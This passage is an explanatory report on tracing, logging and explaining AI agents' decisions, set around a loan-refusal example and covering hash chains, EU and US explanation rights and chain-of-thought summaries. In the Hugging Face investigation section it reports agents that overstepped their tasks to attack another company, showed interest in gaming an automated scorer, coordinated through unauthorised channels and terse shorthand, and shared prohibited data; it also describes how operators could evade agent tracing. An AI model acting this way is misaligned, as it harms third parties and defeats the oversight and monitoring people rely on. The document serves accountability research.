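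An identifier is of little use unless it leads to a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying someone's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. Similarly, the police can look up a car's owner from its number plate, but a passer-by usually can't. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that identifiers indicate which developer is accountable. That would not be enough in the loan case, because the applicant's complaint is against the bank or the credit agency, and the model's developer has neither her application nor her credit file.

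A careless or malicious operator may give its agent no identifier at all. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe how the evidence is then split. The victim sees what the agent does but not whose account it runs on. The vendor that hosts the model has logs of inputs, outputs, times and accounts, but can't see what the agent does in the outside world. They propose a way to connect the two:

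1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. A made-up reference number would do.
2. The agent sends the text to its model, so it enters the vendor's log.
3. The authorised body gives the vendor the text and a narrow time window.
4. The vendor searches its log and finds the account.

Detection was nearly perfect in tests where the operator didn't try to evade it. An operator trying to evade detection could use software to reword everything before it reaches the model, which would remove the reference number. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues build the signal into features of the content that the agent needs for its task, so removing it also makes the agent perform worse. The method requires the vendor to be honest and keep logs. It can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own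 computers, which a determined criminal would probably do if a good enough model were available.

### What the common protocols carry

In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models with tools and data. In 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for linking agents with one another. The lending agent might use MCP to search the bank's policy database and A2A to query the credit agency's agent.

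When an AI agent uses a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the software that provides the tool receives the name of the function to run and its inputs, such as an income of £30,000, and sends back a result. By design, the software doesn't receive the rest of the agent's conversation, so its log can show what the agent asked for but usually not why.

A2A reveals somewhat more about the parties. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its provider, its skills and how others can authenticate themselves to it. A request can become a task with its own identifier and status, which helps investigators follow it. But Google designed A2A so that agents can cooperate without sharing their memory, tools or internal reasoning. The agency's agent can return "low score, two missed payments" without revealing how it matched those payments to the applicant.

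There are good reasons for this design. The agency may not want outsiders to learn how its fraud checks work, and sending less information protects the people in its files. However, neither firm has a complete record. If each firm kept its own agent's reasoning and labelled it with the shared task identifier, a regulator could later combine the two records, but neither protocol requires the firms to do this.

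Records can also easily omit who authorized what. A login token can prove that the lending agent may use the agency's service, but not that the applicant agreed to the check or that the bank allowed its agent to refuse loans without asking an employee. The bank has to record those two permissions separately.

### Making changes visible

Even a complete log is poor evidence if its owner can edit it undetected. Suppose the agency's agent warned that the missed payments might belong to someone with a similar name, and the lending agent ignored the warning. Once the applicant complains, somebody at the bank has a motive to delete the warning from the log, but a hash chain can expose the deletion.

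A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on both the new record and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The loan case has three records. In the first, the lending agent asks about the applicant. In the second, the agency's agent replies with a low score and two missed payments that may belong to someone else. In the third, the lending agent refuses the loan.

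A toy hash function can show the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new record's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from h(0) = 0, and the three records correspond to the numbers 21, 58 and 34. Deleting the warning changes the second record's number from 58 to 40.

| Hash | Original records | With the warning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| h(1) | 7 × 0 + 21 = 21, remainder **21** | 7 × 0 + 21 = 21, remainder **21** |
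| h(2) | 7 × 21 + 58 = 205, remainder **11** | 7 × 21 + 40 = 187, remainder **90** |
| h(3) | 7 × 11 + 34 = 111, remainder **14** | 7 × 90 + 34 = 664, remainder **82** |

Nobody edited the third record, but its hash has changed from 14 to 82 because the calculation uses the second hash. The hash of a fourth record would change too, and so would every later hash in the log. If the bank edits the warning and leaves the old hashes in place, an auditor who repeats the calculation will get 90 where the log has 11.

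The toy function makes forgery easy, because a false second record with the number 155 would also produce 11 and the rest of the chain would still look valid. With SHA-256, no known practical method can find such a replacement.

The bank could still cheat by recalculating every hash from the second record onwards, producing a consistent chain with a false history. To prevent this, somebody outside the bank has to hold a copy of a later hash. If the bank had sent the number 14 to a regulator on the day of the refusal, it couldn't later present a chain ending in 82 as genuine. An outside copy also shows whether the bank has cut records off the end, since a shortened chain is otherwise valid.

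None of this shows that a record was true when somebody wrote it. If the agency confused two people with similar names, the chain will preserve the mistake. It also can't reveal a conversation that nobody logged, or prove who wrote a record. Proving who wrote it requires a digital signature, which the sender makes with a secret key and others check with the matching public key. A signed and chained reply can establish that the agency's agent sent those words and that they haven't changed since. Somebody still has to check the agency's files against the applicant's bank statements to find out whose payments they were.

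### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face incident tested such records at a scale nobody had planned for. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and many were millions of tokens long.

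The records let the investigators work out the order of the main events, how the agents divided the work, and a good deal about the agents' motives. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 expressed interest in how an automated scorer would judge their assigned task, though METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task and then did it anyway, which a log of actions alone could not have shown so clearly.

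More complete records made a large difference. With an early set of about 285 transcripts, the investigators weren't sure that a name on the message board always referred to the same agent. After OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, they could trace almost any message to its author. To see how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity.

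Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR also found about 7% of the transcripts unreliable in places, although OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. A hash chain would not have resolved these problems, because it protects a record only after somebody has written it.

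The investigators couldn't read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. The applicant couldn't repeat this work, and an ordinary court or regulator would struggle to.

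The agents had trouble establishing who had written a message, because anyone could post on the board under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but no independent party had verified who held the key. One agent appears to have relied on a signature without checking it. A signing scheme for banks and credit agencies would need a trusted body to verify who held each key, and software that rejects any message whose signature fails the check.

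It also took the two companies several days to connect the attack with its source. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its systems. Chocron and colleagues point out that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene.

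OpenAI was not monitoring these agents' chains of thought. It says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but the claim comes from the company responsible and concerns a system it expanded after learning what had happened.

An alert might not have been enough in any case. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert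 is false. This rule may help as much as the monitor, because it sets in advance what staff should do when they are unsure.

Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators relied almost entirely on what the agents had written, and that neither report mentions any attempt to read the models' internal computation. The investigators also couldn't question the main model afterwards, because OpenAI had locked it away. Henry concedes that the tools for reading a model's internals are immature and work poorly on long episodes like this one. Still, a preserved model would at least have let the investigators rerun some of the situations with one detail changed.

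### When the messages stop being readable

Many messages on the board ran task numbers, times and abbreviations together without spaces. METR found them difficult to interpret without a lot of context. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar problems. People with a shared background abbreviate too, but a manager can usually still follow what two bank clerks write to each other.

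Engineers also have reasons to replace text on purpose. Putting a message into words loses information, as it does between a model's own steps, and the receiving model must process the text from the beginning. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, Pham and colleagues (2023) had models debate by exchanging lists of numbers that blended many possible words, instead of choosing one word at a time. On five reasoning tasks, this worked 0.5% to 5% better than debating in ordinary language. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to transfer stored internal results directly from one model to another, which was about 3% to 5% more accurate than sending text and roughly twice as fast.

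If two models exchanged internal data directly, without converting it to text, a deployer could log the exchange and protect the log with a hash chain, but nobody would be able to read it. For now, direct exchange requires access to the internals of both models, so a bank and a credit agency that use different closed models have to send text or something like it. A developer that runs thousands of its own agents already has that access. Readable messages are therefore most at risk of being replaced inside the companies that develop the models, where outsiders have the least visibility.

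Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody is recording. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents had learned to communicate by other means even though the tool was switched off. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents learned this behaviour from training in which they benefited from cooperating. If so, providing a good official channel may not stop agents from using unofficial ones.

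To keep messages between agents readable, a developer could require agents to communicate in ordinary language through one logged channel and treat any other contact as an incident. OpenAI has partly similar plans to escalate cases of unauthorised coordination between agents and to train agents to better resist messages from unverified sources. Developers could also adapt the test that rewords a chain of thought to check for hidden messages. A separate model would rephrase each message before delivery, leaving names and figures unchanged, and the developer would check whether the agents then cooperated less well.

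Reports of opaque serial depth, which measures how much a model can compute without an interpretable step, could also cover groups of agents. If one model passes its internal state directly to another, the hidden computation continues in the second model. Counting it as a single computation would stop a developer from lowering the reported depth by dividing the work among several models.

All of these measures take time and reduce accuracy somewhat. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a loan decision. The delay and lost accuracy would matter more to a company that runs thousands of agents on a research problem, where a monitor would also have the most to read.

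### European logging duties and the price of keeping everything

The EU's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

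These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The applicant's bank therefore has until December 2027 to comply with these two articles.

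Article 12 refers to "events" and doesn't mention chains of thought or messages between agents. A log containing the query, the reply and the refusal might well satisfy it, even if the log gave no reasons for the refusal. The article also doesn't require hash chains or a shared identifier that would let a regulator match the bank's log with the agency's. Keeping logs for six months could be too short if the applicant first hears about the mistaken payments when another lender refuses her a year later.

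Keeping everything for longer raises privacy concerns. A full record of the loan case would contain the applicant's income and debts, and quite possibly the missed payments of someone who never dealt with the bank. Chan and colleagues note that deployers may choose not to store agents' inputs to respect users' privacy, and they list concentration of power among the concerns their measures raise. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, recommends activity logs for tracing agents' behaviour and also describes deleting them after a certain period to protect privacy. To do both, a deployer has to decide how long its logs are likely to be useful.

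People could also misuse central logs. For example, a government could plant a distinctive phrase on a dissident website and ask a vendor whose agents had read it. To guard against this, Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors authenticate each tracing request, limit how many they accept and record them for audit.

Deleting a record from a hash chain makes it impossible to verify that record's link to the next. The bank can avoid this by building the chain from a separate hash of each record instead of the record itself, so that it can later delete the record and keep the hash. It should add a long random number to each record before hashing, and delete that number along with the record. Otherwise someone who suspected that the entry was "two missed payments" could hash that phrase and see whether it matched.

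The bank could then keep an index of just the times, task identifiers and hashes for years, and delete the contents much sooner. Both firms would have to stop deleting after a complaint, because the agency holds the reasoning that matched the two payments to the applicant.

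## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

Even if the bank and the credit agency keep good records, a refused loan applicant still has to get useful information from those records. In the European Union, she can demand the data behind the refusal and an explanation of how software used it. In the United States, the lender has to give her its main reasons, though neither right entitles her to a model's chain of thought.

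### What the GDPR offers

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their side of the case, contest the decision and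 have a human intervene.

If a bank refuses a loan application that no employee has read, the refusal is solely automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice largely rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies a score and the bank makes the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's guide *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, the score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The applicant may therefore be able to demand an explanation from both the bank and the credit agency.

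Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in this context only in the non-binding preamble. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that it did.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the EU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

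Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" when it calculated her credit score. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough. The company provided nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK went back to court. The Vienna judges saw clear signs that what the company had told her was untrue, because the score it sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment it had actually used treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

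An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

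The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The judges based this on the purpose of Article 22, since people can't easily contest a decision when they don't understand the reasons for it.

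A formula by itself is not concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A company can't escape the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, but left that for the Vienna court to decide.

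The Court treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. CK can check her data through the ordinary right to a copy, and the explanation of the logic doesn't have to let her check it. If the Vienna court confirms that the score she received differed from the one the company used, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to explain further, citing a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

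Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state can't fix the outcome in advance. The judges also relied on the GDPR's preamble, under which protecting trade secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

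In the loan case, the credit agency might have to show a judge exactly how it matches payments to people. The judge could then let the agency tell the applicant only that it had relied on her surname and date of birth, which would be enough for her to suspect a mix-up. The weakness of this procedure is that the applicant has to trust that the judge understood the material she couldn't see. The Vienna court needed an expert to examine a credit score, and a language model would be considerably harder to examine.

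### The AI Act's additional right

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

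The main advantage of Article 86 of the AI Act over Article 22 of the GDPR is that the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. A bank that has an employee approve its AI lending agent's refusals would still owe an explanation. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that the GDPR may limit its practical impact.

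It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies to lending. The 2026 AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, including the logging duties for credit scoring, until December 2027 for all Annex III systems. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right already applies. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

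A bank could argue that it owes no explanation yet because no lending system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators would have postponed the right to an explanation if they had wanted to. She could add that the Omnibus justifies the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and that a bank can explain a refusal without either. Her argument fits the wording of the timetable better, but the text does not settle the matter.

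The age of the software may also matter. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the law firm COBALT, the new requirements will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes substantially. If a court extended that exemption to Article 86, a bank could avoid the duty for some time by keeping its old system. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for the applicant's claim.

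### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

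The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just tell the applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, but it must disclose a real reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

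In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex algorithms. It took the position that a lender cannot use its model's opacity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B and doesn't depend on either circular.

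Suppose the applicant's letter gives "insufficient credit history" as the reason, but the lending agent refused her because of the two missed payments. The letter would breach the American rule even if her credit history was short. Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help her more directly. Because the bank relied on a credit agency's report, it must name the agency and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. Once she disputes an error, the agency must investigate, usually within 30 days. If the missed payments belong to someone with a similar name, the investigation could solve her problem without anyone explaining the model.

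### What would have changed the decision

The Court suggested that a company could tell people how different data would have changed the result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the facts that would have produced a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the technique in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without having to understand the model.

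To find such an explanation, a computer looks for altered facts, x′, that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's output on the altered data, and y′ is the output she wanted. The first part is large when the model's output is still far from the one she wanted. The second part, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first part, and the computer raises it until the output is close enough to the one she wanted.

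A simple credit formula shows how this works. All amounts are in thousands of euros, and the pass mark is 50:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

The applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, so her score is 80 − 45, or 35, which is 15 points too low. An income of 47.5 would raise her score to 95 − 45, or 50, and a debt of 10 would raise it to 80 − 30, also 50. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had earned €7,500 more, or if she had owed €5,000 less. It could also describe a mixture, such as an income of 43 and a debt of 12.

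Which explanation is "closest" depends on how the bank measures distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the typical spread of that factor among people in the data. (They use the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median.) Suppose the spread is 15 for income and 4 for debt:

| | Income | Debt | Score | Change in thousands | Change relative to typical spread |
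|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real application | 40 | 15 | 35 | – | – |
| Higher income | 47.5 | 15 | 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 / 15 = 0.5 |
| Lower debt | 40 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 5 / 4 = 1.25 |

The change to the debt is smaller in euros, but the change to the income is smaller relative to how much each amount varies. The bank has to choose a measure, and it can't determine mathematically which one is fair.

The bank's choice of explanation affects what the applicant can do. She may be able to pay off €5,000 over a year, but she probably can't arrange a raise of €7,500. More importantly, suppose €5,000 of the recorded debt belongs to the person with the similar name. Her true debt is then €10,000, and she should have received the loan. She may notice the mistake if the bank mentions only debt, but an explanation that mentions only income, though true, gives her no reason to check the debt. A bank should therefore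 give applicants both explanations and the figures it used.

American lenders face a similar choice when they select their principal reasons. The commentary on Regulation B lets them compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose people who just pass average 43 points on income and 12 on debt, and an applicant who is turned down scores 37 and 3. She is 6 points behind them on income and 9 on debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, who average 50 and 14, she is 13 points behind on income and 11 on debt, so income is the main reason. A bank that scored only these two factors would probably list both, but if it scored fifty and had room for four reasons, the method of comparison could determine whether it tells her about her debt.

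Counterfactual explanations have other limits. They describe a past decision, and the bank may still refuse the applicant next year if it uses a different formula. They also don't justify the formula. The applicant learns that €5,000 less debt would have been enough, but not why debt counts for more than income. If the bank also deducted points for her postcode, it could give her two true explanations without mentioning this.

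### Can the model's own reasons count?

Both legal systems require the lender to give the applicant the real reasons for a decision. The Court of Justice requires the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the factors that the lender actually considered. A lending agent built on a language model can explain its own decision in a polite, specific letter within seconds, but models' stated reasons often omit things that influenced their answers. A bank that forwards such a letter without checking it doesn't know whether it has told the applicant the truth.

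A raw trace can leave out the same factors, although the agent at least wrote it before the decision. The Court's objection to a detailed description of every step also seems to apply to twenty pages of an agent's working notes. The notes may also include details of the other person's missed payments. If they do, the bank would have to involve the authority or a court before handing them over.

A tested counterfactual comes closer to what the law requires. The bank can rerun the same version of the agent many times with one fact changed, since it can't solve a simple equation for a language model. Suppose the agent approves the original application in 6 of 200 runs, in 164 of 200 when the debt falls to 10, and in 8 of 200 when only the postcode changes. The bank can then tell the applicant that her debt made a large difference and that her postcode made little or none by itself.

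| | What it offers the applicant | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale written afterwards | A short, readable reason | The reason may be plausible and have played no part in the decision |
| Raw trace | The agent's working notes from before the decision | The notes may be too long to follow and may omit what tipped the decision |
| Tested counterfactual | Evidence that changing a fact changes the outcome | The bank may test the wrong facts or report only the convenient ones |

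If the debt appears in both the application and the credit agency's reply, the bank must change it in both places for the test, or the agent may react to the contradiction. Testing facts separately would also miss any that matter only in combination. Still, another expert with access to the same agent can check the result by repeating the test, whereas reading a fluent letter is not enough to check it.

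The three forms work best together. The bank can use the trace to find likely reasons, test those along with others missing from the trace, such as postcode, and then have the model write up the results in plain language. A letter produced this way should have a good chance of satisfying the Court's standard, provided it also tells the applicant which data the bank used and how it reached the decision. A letter that only reports the agent's own account of its reasoning should not satisfy it.

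### The burden on the person refused

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected to this approach in their 2017 article *Slave to the Algorithm?*. They argued that individual rights put the work on people who mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use them. For example, in CK's dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, which then sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would have persisted as she did. Later applicants should have an easier time, because some of the delay came from legal questions that the Court has now answered.

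Individual explanations can also fail to reveal unfairness that appears only across many cases. Suppose a bank tolerates less debt from residents of one district than from equally well-paid residents of another. It could truthfully tell each person it refuses that she would have been approved with less debt. None of them would learn from this explanation that the bank would have accepted the same debt from someone with the same pay in the other district.

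People can't make a proper appeal without an explanation. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) writes in a manual for businesses that an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. An applicant is also the person most likely to notice if two payments in her file belong to someone else, an error that a regulator's statistics would not reveal.

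Edwards and Veale are right that explaining decisions to individuals is a poor way to police a whole industry. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need from a company, so they don't have to wait for letters to applicants. Individual rights can also expose patterns when people combine what they learn. Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers.

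### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These requests may become harder to make under the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights campaigners, objects that Article 22, which now prohibits automated decisions with some exceptions, would instead permit them under certain conditions. A bank could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. EDRi also warns that organisations could refuse, delay or charge for access requests they considered abusive or excessive.

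Governments seem to have doubted at least part of this. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states no longer contained the change to Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Limits on access requests could do as much damage as a weaker Article 22. A company might be quickest to call requests abusive when hundreds of drivers or borrowers submit them together, which is when the requests are most likely to reveal a pattern. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that if companies have to document less, individuals may find violations harder to prove, and authorities and courts may have to reconstruct facts that companies previously had to write down.

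## Commercial secrecy and who may see the reasoning

A bank may be unable to show a loan applicant its lending agent's chain of thought because the bank has never seen it. The bank licenses the model from a developer, and the leading American developers usually give customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text.

### From hidden reasoning to summaries

OpenAI set the precedent in September 2024 with o1, one of the first reasoning models. ChatGPT users saw only a summary of o1's reasoning. Software developers who built products on the model didn't get even a summary, although they paid for every token of the hidden text. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* describes two motives. OpenAI feared that the raw text could contain unsafe material, and that showing it would create pressure to clean it up in training, which would make it useless for monitoring. It also wanted to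 stop competitors from distilling its model.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full chain of thought to all users. Users liked this, partly because they could check how the model had reached its conclusion. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to build R1. For a while Anthropic also showed Claude's full reasoning, but it moved to summaries with Claude 4 later that year, and Google did the same with Gemini.

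DeepSeek could hardly have hidden R1's reasoning, because it published the model's weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model like R1 on their own computers can see all the text it produces.

| Developer | What ordinary customers see | What selected outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary | Raw reasoning, in METR's pilot and the Hugging Face investigation |
| Anthropic | A summary | Raw reasoning, in METR's pilot; a METR team now works inside the company |
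| Google | A summary | Raw reasoning, in METR's pilot |
| Makers of open-weight models | Everything, if they run the model themselves | The same as customers |

Davies and Bearman rate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as "partial" on outside access to reasoning and model design. A bank that needs complete records could instead run an open-weight model itself. The model would probably be less capable, and the bank would have to maintain the system.

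### Which reasons hold, and against whom

Distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output, is a good reason not to show raw reasoning to every customer. A model learns more from worked steps than from answers alone, and a competitor can collect the steps by signing up as an ordinary user. But distillation takes many examples. A competitor would learn almost nothing from one trace about one loan, and from ten thousand it would mostly learn how the bank refuses applicants. A regulator doesn't build models, so distillation gives the developer no reason to withhold the reasoning from it, though the developer can fairly ask it to store the text securely and not pass it on.

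The second reason is that, as Davies and Bearman note, models sometimes write dangerous information in a chain of thought and leave it out of the answer. A model asked about a disease might write out how to make the pathogen spread faster, then omit this from its answer. Developers should filter such text before outsiders read it. This problem hardly affects lending, and governments already handle secrets of this kind.

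The worry about training pressure can apply to a regulator as well as to the public. If a regulator fined banks whenever an agent wrote something ugly about an applicant, developers would have a motive to train agents to stop writing such sentences while leaving the refusals unchanged. The regulator can reduce this risk by punishing conduct and using the text only as evidence. It could also forbid developers to train against the text, but it would need access to training records to enforce the ban. The worry therefore supports limits on how a regulator uses the reasoning, and if anything is a reason to let the regulator see more.

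Traces may contain a person's debts, illnesses or messages, so privacy is a strong reason not to publish them. It does not justify withholding the applicant's own data from her, though the bank would have to remove details of the stranger with the similar name. A data protection authority may need to see both people's data to sort out the mix-up. An evaluator studying a model's general behavior usually needs neither person's data, and could work with test cases or with traces from which the developer has removed names.

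Leaks about architecture are harder to contain than leaks of reasoning traces, because traces are valuable to competitors in bulk, whereas an evaluator may accidentally reveal a new design idea in a single sentence. Anthropic has said that information about architecture carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks", and that it would generally seek to share such information with evaluators only where it is highly relevant to a risk assessment. Yet if a chain of thought shows no bad plan, an evaluator who knows nothing about the design can't tell whether the model had no such plan or didn't need to write it out. Reporting the model's opaque serial depth would help, provided somebody independent checks the number.

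None of the five reasons justifies withholding the reasoning from a regulator or court that is investigating a particular harm, though some justify conditions on access, such as secure rooms and limits on copying. The Court of Justice already takes roughly this approach to trade secrets in automated decisions.

### What a summary can lose

Developers normally use another language model to write the summary. In shortening the reasoning, that model is likely to drop small doubts and abandoned ideas, which are often what an investigator wants. Suppose the lending agent wrote, "These payments may belong to someone else, but the score is low anyway." A summary saying that the agent "considered the applicant's payment history" would be accurate, but it would conceal the agent's doubt about whether the payments were the applicant's.

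Summaries also hide changes in the reasoning. If a model has begun to write in a private shorthand, a summariser will turn it back into fluent English, and readers won't notice that the original has become illegible. They also can't run faithfulness tests that alter the model's original steps. Davies and Bearman stress that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's published scores without the raw text.

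A summary can leave out more of what influenced a decision than the raw reasoning already did. Suppose a postcode influenced 100 refusals, the raw reasoning mentioned it in 60, and the summaries kept the mention in 40 of those. A reader of the summaries would miss the postcode's influence in 60 cases, and could not tell how many of those omissions the summariser had introduced.

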